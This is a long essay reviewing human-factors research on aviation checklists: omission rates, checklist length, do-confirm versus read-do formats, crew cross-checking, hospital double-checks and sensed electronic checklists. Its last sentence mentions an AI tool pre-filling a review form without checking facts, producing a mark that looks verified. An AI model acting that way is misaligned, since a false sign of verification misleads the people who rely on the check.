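Some of the few numbers in this debate come from nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a guide to estimating human error, for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Degani and Wiener take two estimates from the 1983 edition. The probability of an error per item is 1 in 100 on a checklist with no way to tick off items, and 3 in 1,000 on a checklist with one.

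If *p* is the chance of omitting an item and the list has *n* items, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the three lengths that airlines used, the nuclear estimates give:

| Number of items | At least one omission, without tick marks | At least one omission, with tick marks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 14% |
| 81 | 56% | 22% |

On these figures, a crew using the 81-item list without tick marks would miss at least one item on more than half of its flights. Tick marks lower the risk enough that a list of about 43 items with them has the same chance of an omission as a list of 13 without them.

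The calculation assumes that omissions are independent. In a cockpit they probably cluster, because a crew that loses its place may skip several lines together. Suppose the 81 items fall into 27 runs of three, and the crew misses each entire run once in 100 times. The crew still misses each item at the same rate, but the chance of at least one omission drops from 56 to 24 per cent. Each lapse, however, now leaves out three items instead of one.

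The estimates also describe nuclear plant operators, so the percentages for airline crews are only illustrations. Pilots run their lists far more often, usually with a colleague listening, and it's not obvious whether these differences would raise or lower the rate.

Even if the figures were exactly right, they would not prove that a short list is safer. The formula gives a pilot the same 1 in 100 chance of missing "Flaps" on a list of 81 items as on a list of 13. The longer list has more omissions because it has more items to omit, including some that are not on the shorter list. Showing that extra items endanger the flaps check would require evidence that *p* rises with length. Degani and Wiener quote Swain and Guttmann's view that it may, and report that many pilots complained about inadvertently skipping items on long lists. Both are reasons to suspect an effect, but neither shows how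 large it is.

Crews reuse an ordinary cockpit checklist card on the next flight, so ticking off items on it is awkward. Some pilots marked the card with a grease pencil, but this was cumbersome, especially at night. While waiting for the fuel truck, several pilots at one airline pulled down the 737's retractable compass and left it in view to remind them about the fuel.

U.S. Air Force transports used a better device, the scroll checklist, a strip of paper that the pilot wound past a marker line one item at a time. It showed the current item but kept no record of skipped ones. A mechanical checklist solved that problem with plastic slides that the pilot moved over each item after completing it, leaving unfinished items visible. Only one major U.S. airline used mechanical or electrically lit versions, and only for the before-take-off and landing lists.

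A spoken completion call confirms that the whole checklist is done, as a tick confirms a single item. One crew at Chicago, rushing to leave after a late arrival, had not finished the before-start checklist when a mechanic asked to push the aircraft back. They realized it was unfinished only after starting the engines, when the mechanic had trouble disconnecting the tow bar and asked whether a hydraulic system was under pressure. He was not hurt. After the incident, the pilot who reported it kept the checklist card on top of the radar screen until the list was complete. Degani and Wiener recommend printing the completion call as the last item, because they saw many pilots mumble or omit it when it wasn't on the list.

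A tick doesn't prove that a task was done. *Checklist Design Reconsidered* (2020) compared 98 logs from a digital checklist for treating badly injured patients with video of what the teams did. Some users had ticked tasks that nobody had performed, and some had left completed tasks unticked. Swain and Guttmann's lower error rate concerns omissions. Ticking items is a good way to keep one's place, but it protects much less against completing the checklist as a ritual.

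### Few direct tests of length

Giving similar people the same task with checklists of different lengths could settle much of this, but such experiments are hard to find. In *Is Less More When Using and Creating Checklists?*, Rousey and Sharma (2007) reported that they had found no research on checklist length, so they ran their own small test at Northrop Grumman, an aerospace company.

Twenty people used checklists to judge how easy websites were to use. They were comfortable with computers but had never evaluated a web page in this way. Each person reviewed two websites with two of four lists, which ranged from 25 to 300 items. They missed problems when they used the shorter lists and gave up before the end of the longer ones.

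That result supports both sides of the argument, but only weakly. Rousey and Sharma presented it on conference slides without figures, so readers can't tell how many people gave up or at what list length. The longer lists also contained more specific questions, which could have helped people find problems regardless of the number of items. The participants were novices using a list to discover faults, whereas an airline crew uses a familiar list to confirm work it has just done. A crew would be more likely to run the list badly than to abandon it openly.

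They proposed asking a few questions first and then building a list to suit the answers. For a website without input forms, for instance, the list would leave out items about forms. This would remove the many items that participants had marked as not applicable, without removing anything relevant. However, one wrong answer to the first few questions could hide a whole group of items.

Burian (2006) wrote in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* that human-factors specialists offered relatively little guidance to designers of emergency checklists, who generally relied on the requirements of the aircraft's systems, precedent and their own judgement. The choice between 13 items and 50 on a normal checklist also rests largely on judgement.

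### Divide a long list into short blocks

When a designer can't remove items, Degani and Wiener recommend dividing them. The designer can make separate lists for separate moments. An airline could cover everything from the gate to the runway with two lists, or with five: preflight, before start, after start, taxi and before take-off. The designer can also keep one list but group its items by system, such as hydraulics or electrics, and leave a visible gap between groups.

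They base this partly on the limits of working memory, which matter less with a printed card, and on psychologist George Miller's 1956 observation that people can combine related items into larger units. Grouping more clearly helps crews find their place. If a radio call interrupts a crew in the hydraulics block, they can restart that block. With 20 items in four blocks of five, they would repeat at most five lines, while restarting the whole list could mean repeating almost all of it.

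It also helps if the blocks follow the layout of the cockpit, so that the pilot can work down one panel and then the next, touching each control on the way. The position of the hand then gives a second clue to the pilot's place on the list, and skipping an item interrupts a familiar movement. Another reason Degani and Wiener recommend touching or pointing to controls is that the finger keeps the eye on the item.

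Dividing a checklist into blocks doesn't reduce the number of checks. On the nuclear estimate, a crew that runs 81 items in nine blocks of nine still has a 56 per cent chance of omitting at least one, unless the grouping makes omissions rarer. Separate lists also create more chances to forget a whole list, as the crew at Detroit forgot the taxi checklist. Degani and Wiener thought a single list of 76 items "somewhat absurd" (softened to "somewhat extreme" in the journal), but they did not want every list divided.

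Printing checklist items in a block can also encourage the shortcut that some pilots had invented. If four hydraulic items are grouped, a crew may be tempted to call all four and accept one answer. The grouping should therefore determine where a crew pauses or restarts, but the crew should still check and answer each item separately.

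## Sixty observed flights, and confirming work versus reading out each step

Degani and Wiener saw pilots turn do-confirm checklists into read-do ones, but they did not count how often it happened. Dismukes and Berman did so almost twenty years later in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), which reports on 60 ordinary airline flights between 2005 and 2008. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and recorded every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small. He observed 58 of the flights at two large airlines, one American and one foreign, and scheduling problems limited him to two at a third.

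Before each flight, Berman studied the airline's manual for that type of aircraft. He took notes in the cockpit and wrote them up straight afterwards, and the researchers later sorted the events into types. They called the events deviations rather than errors because some were sensible. A pilot who delays a routine call because a controller is speaking has probably chosen well. The researchers did not try to separate deliberate deviations from accidental ones, since an observer can seldom tell the difference.

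Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 314 concerned the operation of the aircraft itself, and 391 concerned monitoring, which is the pilots' duty to keep track of the aircraft and of each other. The remaining 194 concerned checklists:

| What the pilots did | Times observed | Times someone corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a do-confirm list as read-do | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without a proper look | 43 | 7 |
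| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not start the list | 13 | 10 |
| All checklist deviations | 194 | 28 |

Someone caught and corrected 14 per cent of the checklist deviations. In ten of the 28 corrections, one pilot had forgotten to call for a list and the other suggested it. Without those forgotten lists, the figure falls to 10 per cent. A forgotten list is probably easier to catch because the other pilot is waiting to hear it, whereas a badly run list can sound much like a mistake-free one.

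Only one of the 48 changes of format was corrected, which is understandable. To correct one, a pilot would have to ask a colleague to put the card down, do the flow and start again, usually with nothing visibly wrong. Some of the 42 incomplete items were also minor, such as answering "set" when the procedure called for a number. Dismukes and Berman found that people corrected 18 per cent of deviations of all kinds, compared with 36 per cent in an earlier observational study and 63 per cent in a simulator study. They attributed the difference partly to having recorded so many minor deviations.

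Other deviations were plainly dangerous. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots should have been looking outside.

### How often, and with what effect

The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight was a small share of the opportunities for them. One of the airlines had ten checklists with 197 calls and answers in total, so 3.2 deviations works out to 1.6 per hundred calls and answers. Dismukes and Berman think the true rate was probably well under 1 per cent, because a pilot can go wrong on each line in several ways, by not answering, using the wrong words or not looking.

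Counting checklist lines instead of whole checklists makes some habits look rarer than they are, because a change of format affects every line on a list. If every flight had ten checklists, the crews ran about 600 and converted 48 of them, or 8 per cent, from do-confirm to read-do. The share of do-confirm lists they converted would be higher if some of the 600 had a different format to begin with.

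The researchers traced the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights. Of the 518 deviations on those flights, 89 per cent had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set wrongly. Only five of those 44 were checklist deviations. A low number is to be expected because the checklist is a backup, and running it badly matters only on a flight where something is already wrong.

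The study had only one observer, so nobody can check how reliably he noticed deviations. He recorded more checklist deviations in the aircraft and procedures he knew best. He had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. The crews had agreed to his presence and may have been more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that all six habits occur on ordinary flights at well-run airlines, but the counts of 48, 43 and 42 are too close to show which habit is most common.

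The counts also bear on the unsettled question of checklist length. At the airline with 197 calls and answers, 80 came before taxi and 19 during the descent. Across all 60 flights, Berman saw 83 checklist deviations before taxi and 33 during the descent. The rate per line was therefore higher in the descent, although it should have been higher before taxi if long lists were the main reason for careless checking. The comparison is rough, because the 80 lines belonged to three separate lists and the item counts come from one aircraft type. Still, it suggests that the crew's other tasks at the time may matter as much as the number of lines.

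### Why crews merge the flow and the list

At one airline, the flying pilot called for the "in-range" checklist during the descent. The other pilot was then supposed to turn on the seat belt sign, check the cabin pressurisation and scan the flight instruments for failure warnings, among other things. The checklist itself then repeated the first two steps but not the scan. The crews Berman watched usually went straight to the checklist and did each item as they read it. A pilot who does that checks the pressurisation only once and never scans the instruments.

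The gap arises because the designer of a do-confirm list can leave things out. In *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, Barshi, Mauro and colleagues recommend including only critical items, such as the flaps, and representative items, which each stand for a group of actions. If all the engine readings are normal, for example, the crew must have carried out the start sequence correctly, so one line can cover it. A read-do list has to contain every action, because nothing else will prompt the crew. Pilots therefore cannot safely switch formats just by using the card differently.

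Some airlines made the opposite choice. One checklist in the study repeated almost everything in the flow that preceded it, and Dismukes and Berman suspect that pilots found it simpler to skip the flow and do the work once, from the card. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a shorter account of the study, Berman and Dismukes (2010) observe that many people find it hard to check something carefully twice within a short time. The second check feels like a waste of attention. They advise airlines to remove excessive repetition, say which items need a second look, and explain to pilots why.

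A crew that merges the flow and the checklist still does everything once if the checklist repeats the whole flow, but leaves some of the work undone if the checklist is short. A short checklist is still the better choice if it makes crews less likely to merge the two, as one manufacturer hopes, but the study did not measure that.

The researchers' other explanation is time pressure, since merging the flow and the list saves a step when a crew has many tasks to finish before departure. Yet crews on the 15 late flights did not deviate significantly more than crews on the 42 that were on time. Lateness is a crude measure of time pressure, because crews can be very rushed for part of an on-time flight, but the result doesn't support the idea that only delayed crews deviate.

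James Albright, a pilot who writes and lectures on flight safety, argues that crews should give up the flow and run every list line by line. He says he has timed several examples, and the flow followed by the list always took longer than the list alone. On the Gulfstream business jet he used to fly, pilots took pride in racing through the flow after starting the engines, and he noticed that they occasionally missed three of the 22 items on the list. He thinks pilots who have completed a flow believe they have finished, so they rush the list and see what they expect to see. This is one pilot's experience, and he gives no count of what the same pilots missed when they read each step aloud. But he identifies the main weakness of do-confirm, which is that doing the work first gives people a reason to think the check is unnecessary.

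### Looking at a wrong setting and seeing the right one

On one observed flight, a first officer called out the checklist item for the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The captain looked at the switch, which was off, and answered "On".

Dismukes and Berman describe several ways a pilot can give a wrong answer in good faith. He may remember setting a control a minute ago, when the memory is from an earlier flight. He may say the expected words automatically, without noticing that he hasn't looked. Or he may look straight at the control, as this captain did, and see it in the position he expects instead of its actual one. They call this looking without seeing. It is especially hard to prevent because the pilot has followed the procedure.

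A pilot who has just finished the flow expects to find the flap lever at 15. If he only glances at it, he relies on that expectation for what he didn't have time to see. Dismukes and Berman note that people need to look at an item for about three-tenths of a second to process it adequately. A pilot who answers in under a second, as the first officer of Delta 1141 did, can hardly look properly at a lever, a gauge and a light.

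PRISM states that the more predictable an action is, the more likely an error becomes. That is too sweeping for work in general, since practice makes people better at most tasks. It is more plausible for checking, because a checker who has always found the setting correct has less reason to look for a wrong one.

The crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed the same wrong setting three times before a fatal accident on 14 August 2005. The aircraft left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague with its pressurisation system in manual mode, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The pilots should have returned it to automatic, but they missed it during their preflight preparation, on the before-start checklist and on the after-take-off checklist. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned them about the cabin pressure, but they apparently mistook it for the take-off configuration warning. They lost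 consciousness, and the autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

Nobody can know whether the Helios pilots looked at the selector, but Berman saw a similar sequence on an ordinary flight. Only a few of one airline's 737s required the first officer to switch the pressurisation to flight mode after engine start. On one of these, the first officer forgot the step, perhaps from habit, and the crew then failed to notice the wrong setting during two checklists that covered the panel.

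Such cases cast some doubt on Degani and Wiener's advice to check the flaps twice. Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, who include Degani himself, warn that once people believe they have done something, a second prompt is unlikely to change their minds. They suggest making the second check a different kind of test. The crew could set the flaps after starting the engines, confirm them on the list before taxi, and then briefly push the throttles forward near the runway. If the flaps are up, the take-off warning should sound whatever the pilots believe, so the test doesn't depend on the same pilots looking at the same lever again. This test would not have helped at Detroit, where the warning had no power, and it does not reveal flaps that are down but at the wrong angle.

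Pilots can also make the glance more deliberate. Berman admired a first officer who pointed to each item on the overhead panel as he called it out. The pointing drew both pilots' eyes to the switch and slowed the checklist a little. Answering with a value, such as "fifteen", may also encourage pilots to look properly. Dismukes and Berman recommend a slow, deliberate pace in general, but they did not measure how many errors it prevents.

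### Why experience doesn't correct the habit

Dismukes and Berman think that a pilot's checking can deteriorate over the years without the pilot noticing. After a bad landing, the pilot feels the bump and can do better next time. But settings are nearly always right, so a pilot who answers a checklist item without looking usually notices nothing wrong.

A pilot can learn little from the results of skipping the look. Suppose, using invented figures, that the flow leaves the flaps wrong once in 1,000 flights, and that a pilot who flies 500 times a year never looks at them during the check. On average he will give one false answer every two years, and even then a colleague or a warning may prevent any harm. On the other 999 flights, his answer is correct and the shortcut saves him a second or two.

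Running a checklist quickly or from memory may come to look like skill. Highly practised actions naturally become fast and fluent, and reading each line of a familiar list takes effort. Dismukes and Berman want instructors to tell pilots plainly that rushing a checklist or reciting it from memory shows poor judgement, not proficiency. They also doubt that telling pilots to follow procedures will do much on its own, particularly when airlines press them to leave on time.

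Dismukes and Berman propose creating the missing feedback in training. An instructor could take one pilot aside and ask him to make a deliberate mistake to see whether the other catches it. A simulator could present a fault that only a careful check would reveal. Researchers could record how long pilots' eyes rest on each item. All three methods test whether a pilot looks, which spoken answers don't show. Dismukes and Berman ask for experiments to find out whether these suggestions work.

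A reminder has a similar weakness if nobody looks at it. Many pilots turn on the taxi light when a controller clears them to land, to remind themselves later that they have clearance. Several of the observed pilots did this, but only one habitually checked the light's switch at the same point on every approach. For the others, the reminder would work only if they happened to notice it.

### Who corrects whom

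When monitoring the pilot flying, captains trapped 27.9 per cent of first officers' deviations, while first officers trapped only 12.1 per cent of captains'. Both figures cover all deviations, not just those involving checklists.

The difference is statistically significant but has more than one possible explanation. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer of the captain's deviations or noticed them and kept quiet. Captains generally have more experience, which could make them better at spotting problems. They also flew 37 of the 60 flights and may have chosen the harder ones, so the two groups may have faced different deviations.

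Simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite suggest that rank does affect what people say. Captains tended to correct first officers with commands, while first officers tended to use hints. First officers were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Pilots of either rank who had stayed silent most often explained that they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

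A first officer who points out every harmless slip may make the cockpit tense and find it harder to speak up about something serious later in the flight. Captains have to be selective too, because constant correction discourages open communication. Some of the silence is therefore reasonable, though a pilot can't always tell at the time which slips are harmless.

An organisation should not assume that a subordinate will check a superior's work as effectively as a superior would check a subordinate's. An analyst who reviews a director's figures may see a mistake and say nothing, or mention it too gently for the director to notice, and her signature wouldn't show that this had happened. The rates in the study come from airline pilots, who are trained to challenge each other, so we can't use them to predict how often this happens in an office. Without such training, the problem could well be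 worse.

A superior can make correction easier by asking for it in advance. Some captains tell a new first officer that they expect to make errors and that it is the first officer's job to point them out. Airlines can also prescribe the words. Announcing a number, such as "20 knots fast," is easier for a first officer than telling a captain that he is flying badly. On one observed flight, a checklist item gave the first officer an occasion to raise an omission. The captain had skipped the departure briefing, and when the first officer reached that item, the captain replied, "Got any questions?" The first officer said that he would like a briefing and gave it himself, and the captain then joined in.

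Gawande, in a passage from *The Checklist Manifesto* that Albright quotes, describes how Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins Hospital listed five steps for inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein. Nurses watched for a month and found that doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients. The hospital then authorised the nurses, though junior to the doctors, to stop any doctor who skipped a step. Over the next year, the rate of infection within ten days fell from 11 per cent to zero. The hospital introduced the list, the nurses' authority and a daily question about whether to remove the line at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. But the nurses already knew the steps, and many had been unsure whether it was their place to insist on them.

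But rank is only part of the problem. Even captains failed to correct 72 per cent of their first officers' deviations. If first officers had corrected captains' deviations at the same rate as captains corrected theirs, they would have corrected more than twice as many as they did, but still left most uncorrected.

### When to confirm and when to read out

The FAA's guidance to its inspectors, which Albright quotes, describes the advantages of each method. With do-confirm, pilots can carry out a series of actions quickly from memory and share the workload by working independently. With read-do, they proceed deliberately, one item at a time, and a second pilot can confirm each action. Read-do is less flexible, however, because the crew can't do different tasks at the same time.

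The FAA also states that do-confirm carries a higher inherent risk of missing an item. This seems to contradict Degani and Wiener, who valued do-confirm because it gives the crew two chances. Both views can be right, depending on how often the flow goes wrong and how good the check is. If *f* is the chance that the flow leaves an item wrong, *m* the chance that the check then misses it, and *r* the chance that a read-do crew leaves it wrong, do-confirm is safer when *f* × *m* is less than *r*. Invented figures show how the answer changes:

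| Items the flow leaves wrong, per 1,000 | Share the check misses | Still wrong after do-confirm | Still wrong after read-do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 1 |

In the last row, working from memory is less reliable than reading, and the check misses too many errors to make up for it. The 60 flights give a rough idea of *m*. Berman saw crews set an aircraft system wrongly 62 times, and someone corrected 32 of those errors. If a check misses about half of wrong settings, do-confirm is safer only if the flow goes wrong less than twice as often as reading out each step would. The estimate is rough because some of those systems were not on any checklist and other safeguards made some of the corrections.

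The same reasoning supports read-do for emergencies, where unfamiliar procedures and stress make *f* high. Barshi, Mauro and colleagues would not rely on memory at all in such cases. A normal flow, by contrast, benefits from constant repetition. Outside aviation, read-do should likewise suit occasional work, and do-confirm should suit daily work, provided that people look again when they confirm it.

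Regulators follow this division, though not strictly. CASA's *Aircraft checklists* (2024), guidance from Australia's aviation regulator, favours do-confirm for normal lists and read-do for most abnormal and emergency ones, except for emergency actions so urgent that pilots must do them from memory. Yet in its worked example of a normal list, one pilot calls "landing gear" and the other then lowers it, which is read-do. The FAA's text reports that airlines use both methods successfully for normal lists, and it lets inspectors approve either, although Albright believes the same text should end the argument in favour of reading out each step.

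I know of no controlled comparison of do-confirm and read-do, although one may exist. Dismukes and Berman write that checklists have evolved largely by trial and error and that few studies have tested the assumptions behind them. The preference for do-confirm on normal flights rests on custom, the argument about redundancy, and airlines' long use of it with few accidents.

The closest experiments come from hospitals, and they test whether a second person helps, not whether the work should come before the reading. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarises a simulation in which two nurses identified more medication errors than one. A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone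 caught 66 per cent of the errors, while pairs who checked separately caught 78 per cent.

If the two checks had been independent and equally good, the pair would have caught about 89 per cent of the errors. The second nurse therefore added only about half the predicted improvement. Part of the shortfall is to be expected, because an error that one nurse finds hard to spot is probably hard for another. But the researchers also found evidence of social loafing, in which people try less hard when they share a task. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The double check brought them no significant benefit, whereas experienced nurses' detection rate rose from 63 to 83 per cent.

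Double-checking a set of medicines also took about five minutes longer. A trial of the two checklist formats could use the same method in a flight simulator, with half the crews doing the work first and half reading out each step. Researchers would interrupt both groups at the same moments and count the settings that were still wrong at take-off.

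## Electronic checklists that tick their own items

On some aircraft, a computer acts as the second checker. It displays the checklist, detects the position of the flaps and ticks the item itself. Fatigue and habit do not affect a sensor as they do a colleague. But sensors can fail, and pilots may stop looking at controls that the computer has already checked.

Degani and Wiener point out that a paper card doesn't show which items are finished, doesn't keep track of skipped ones and occupies one hand. A simple electronic checklist can solve all three problems. It marks the current item, changes its colour when the pilot acknowledges it and stores skipped items for later, but it still depends entirely on the pilot's answers. A more elaborate kind also receives signals from the aircraft's switches and systems. Nicholls and Leathley (2000), in *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation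 and Use of Electronic Checklists*, a study for the UK aviation regulator, call the first kind stand-alone and the second sensed.

Degani and Wiener describe two early experiments that compared such devices with paper checklists. In 1980, Rouse and Rouse tested a computer that dimmed each item once it was complete, and its users made fewer errors and finished sooner than with paper. In 1982, they and Hammer tested a sensed checklist in a flight simulator. It also led to fewer errors than paper, but it took longer to complete. The researchers expected training or a better keyboard to remove the delay.

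### How the Boeing 777 checklist works

Boeing's researchers began work on an electronic checklist in the 1980s, after accident studies showed how often crews made mistakes with paper ones. McKenzie and Hartel (1995), in *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck*, described the 777's checklist as the first such system that airlines could modify. Boorman (2001), the designer who later advised Gawande, gives Boeing's own account of how it works in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*. By the time he wrote, 27 operators were flying 320 Boeing 777s, all with the electronic checklist.

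When the crew open a checklist, a box on the screen surrounds the first incomplete item. If that item is "Flaps", the line turns green and the box moves on only when the flaps and slats are in the position planned for take-off, whatever the pilot answers. Sensors can't confirm some items, such as a completed briefing, so the pilot has to mark those as done. If a radio call interrupts the crew, the system keeps their place. The words "checklist complete" appear only after every item is complete.

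Boorman lists 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists and matches each with a feature of the 777 system. Seven of them concern only emergency lists. He also considers a simpler version without sensors, which makes it possible to see which protections depend on them:

| Error with a normal checklist | What happens on the 777 | Does this need sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew skip an item | The box returns to the incomplete item | No |
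| The crew lose their place | The system keeps it | No |
| The crew skip one list and start the next | The skipped list appears first | No |
| A pilot selects the wrong switch | The line does not turn green | Yes |
| A pilot confirms an item that is not done | The line does not turn green | Yes |
| The crew open no list at all before take-off or landing | Nothing prevents it | Not applicable |

The first three errors are memory failures, which a marker and a stored list are enough to deal with. The next two include the ritual checklist, which a stand-alone display does not protect against because a pilot can acknowledge "Flaps" on a screen as mechanically as he can say "Fifteen" aloud. If the Delta crew at Dallas had used a list that sensed the flaps' position, the flaps line should have stayed unticked after the first officer's answer.

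Boorman applies the 777's features to a landing at Houston in February 1996. The captain of a Continental Airlines DC-9 ran the in-range checklist but omitted the item for setting the hydraulic pumps to high flow. The flaps and landing gear did not extend normally. At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 216 knots, far too fast, and the overloaded pilots did not take in the warnings that were sounding. Nobody called for the landing checklist. The captain landed with the wheels up, and everyone on board got out safely.

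On an electronic list, the box would have stopped at the hydraulics line, and Boorman concludes that this would have prevented the accident. That seems likely if the captain missed the line. But without a sensor on the pumps, he could still have marked the item done and moved on.

Boorman's other example is the Detroit crash, where the first officer began the before-take-off list although nobody had run the taxi list. The 777 system would have shown him the taxi list instead, with the flaps line incomplete. Boorman thinks this would very probably have prevented the crash. But it would have worked only if the flap signal had reached the display, and the aircraft's take-off warning had already lost its power supply.

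### How many accidents it might have prevented

To go beyond single cases, Boorman and a colleague searched for accidents involving large two-pilot jets between late 1978 and 2001. They looked briefly at several hundred and closely at 81. For each of the 81, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and, if so, the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two to get a partial "save", so an accident with a 50 per cent chance of a checklist error and an 80 per cent chance of prevention would count as 0.4.

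The simpler version, without sensors or a link to the aircraft's alert messages, scored 8.3 saves in total, and the 777 version scored 15.2. A third version, which did not yet exist, would also alert the crew if they had not completed the lists before take-off or landing. It scored 19.5. So more than half of the 777 version's estimated benefit came from features that needed no connection to the aircraft. That matters for organisations that can put a list on a screen but have nothing to connect it to. In the literature review *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, Myers (2016) points out that pilots of older aircraft are in this position when they use a checklist on a tablet.

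These totals are informed guesses by two Boeing employees. One trained pilots on the 777 checklist and the other was an expert in its design, and Boorman writes that they "were not unbiased". Their search also missed some accidents, which would make the totals too low. More fundamentally, the method counts accidents prevented but not accidents that an electronic checklist might cause, so it could not show whether Boeing had met its goal of avoiding any new kind of error. Myers also mentions a Boeing simulator study in which crews using the electronic checklist made 46 per cent fewer errors than with paper. Boeing did not publish the study, so outsiders cannot check what was counted.

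### Twelve crews in a NASA simulator

A 1990 NASA experiment was better suited to finding new problems. It compared two sensed checklists with a paper one (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*). Twelve crews, each a captain and a first officer from the same large U.S. airline, trained for a day in a simulator and then flew a trip of four short flights. Four crews used each kind of list.

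The two electronic checklists looked alike but required pilots to do different things. With the manual version, a pilot had to touch every item on the screen. The computer then checked the item, moving on if the setting was right and turning the line amber if it was not. With the automatic version, the computer scanned the aircraft as soon as a pilot called up the list and showed all the completed items in green at once. The pilots dealt only with undone items and the roughly 30 per cent of items that the computer could not sense.

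The manual version therefore keeps the pilot's check and adds the machine's. The automatic version ticks items before anyone has looked, so a pilot who sees a column of green lines has little reason to look at the levers. Degani and Palmer reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to a checklist intended to duplicate all of the crew's monitoring. Myers, citing their work, warns that pilots who depend too much on such a list can lose track of the aircraft's state.

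Crews using the automatic version finished the after-start checklist significantly faster than either of the other groups, while the manual version was no faster than paper. But the timings cannot show whether the automatic crews had cut out wasted effort or had stopped checking.

On the last simulated flight, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds just after take-off from San Francisco, where birds had been reported near the runway. Another crew told the controller that they had hit birds. Both engines on the simulated aircraft lost performance, but the right one was far worse, with very little thrust and an audible vibration. Each crew had to decide whether to shut down an engine, and which one.

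In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) analysed those decisions. One of the four crews with paper checklists and five of the eight with electronic ones shut down the left engine, which was the healthier of the two. All twelve crews landed safely. The crews who kept both engines running had talked more about the condition of the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues concluded that making checklists more automatic may discourage crews from gathering information, and that electronic checklists can create problems as well as solve them.

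With so few crews, the result is only suggestive. Six of the twelve made the mistake. Even if the type of checklist had no effect, at most one of those six would fall in the paper group by chance about 27 per cent of the time. The crews who talked more may also have been better crews to begin with. And the crews made the decision in an emergency, so the result is little direct evidence of whether pilots check the flaps less carefully on a routine flight.

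An experienced pilot who sat in the simulator's cockpit formed a different impression. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| What the observer rated | Paper | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and decision-making | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
| Workload management | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Checklists, procedures and aircraft handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The crews using the automatic checklist came first in every row. The observer could see which checklist each crew was using, which may have influenced the ratings. Still, the ratings may be accurate and consistent with the engine decisions. A checklist that ticks most of its own items leaves pilots with more time, and they can appear calm and well organised while knowing less about their engines.

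### Errors that a tick can add

A pilot can reasonably trust a green line that is nearly always right, but may then fail to notice when it is wrong, or when it is correct but doesn't confirm what the pilot needs to know. On the 777, the flaps line turns green when the flaps match the planned setting. If the runway changes and nobody updates the plan, the line could be green even though the flaps are set for a take-off from the old runway.

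A missing message can also mislead pilots. Degani and Wiener quote a report from a pilot leaving San Diego in an aircraft with a Boeing alerting system. The tower relayed word that a hatch seemed to be open, and the cabin was not pressurising. When the captain recalled the stored messages, the screen showed two open doors. The pilot had cleared the screen during a test before starting the engines, as his training required, and believed that any messages that still applied would reappear on their own. They did not, and an informal survey of his colleagues suggested that others thought the same as he had.

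Some early devices had flaws that a designer could easily have avoided. One lost the record of skipped items if the crew switched to another list before finishing the first. One manufacturer used green for completed items while another used it for items still to be done, so a pilot who changed aircraft could mistake unfinished items for completed ones, or the reverse.

A screen can also go blank. Myers notes that the FAA requires airlines to carry the same lists on paper, partly for that reason. Nicholls and Leathley add that pilots should not have to learn a different way of working when they switch to the paper version. A list that ticks its own items conflicts with that advice, because its users get less practice at checking each line.

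### Whether to list what a computer already monitors

If a computer will alert the crew to a wrong setting, the designer could drop that setting from the checklist, as Boeing did on the 757. In Degani and Wiener's account of the dispute, supporters argue that computers monitor far more reliably than people, and that dropping items reduces work and distractions. Opponents reply that computers fail despite their backups, as the take-off warnings did at Detroit and Dallas, and that relying on them might lead to an accident.

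Suppose, for illustration, that crews leave a setting wrong once in 1,000 flights and the computer misses one wrong setting in 1,000. With the computer alone, one error would get through in a million flights. If crews also checked and overlooked one wrong setting in ten, the rate would fall to one in ten million. If trusting the computer made them overlook half, the rate would be one in two million. If they read the answer off the screen instead of looking at the lever, their check would add nothing. The item always takes time, so the case for keeping it depends on whether crews still check independently.

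The 777 adds a third option to Degani and Wiener's choice between listing an item and leaving it out. The item stays on the list, and the computer ticks it. This has an advantage over relying on a warning, because a silent warning can mean either that all is well or that the warning has no power. A line that turns green only on a positive signal should stay unticked if that signal is lost, which gives the crew a reason to look. A sensor stuck in the "complete" position would still produce a false tick. FAA guidance from 1996, which Myers quotes, says that crews may still need to call out some items so that both pilots know the state of the aircraft.

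A machine's tick may replace a person's check if the check serves only to establish a fact, the machine can measure that fact more reliably than a person, and a fault in the machine leaves the item unticked. A sensor can meet these conditions for flap position. But it cannot judge whether 15 degrees is the right setting for today's runway, and it does not give the pilots the knowledge of their aircraft that they will need if an engine fails a minute later. The tick must also come from a measurement, because a pilot who presses "done" without looking, or an AI tool that pre-fills a review form without checking the facts, produces a mark that looks the same as a verified one.

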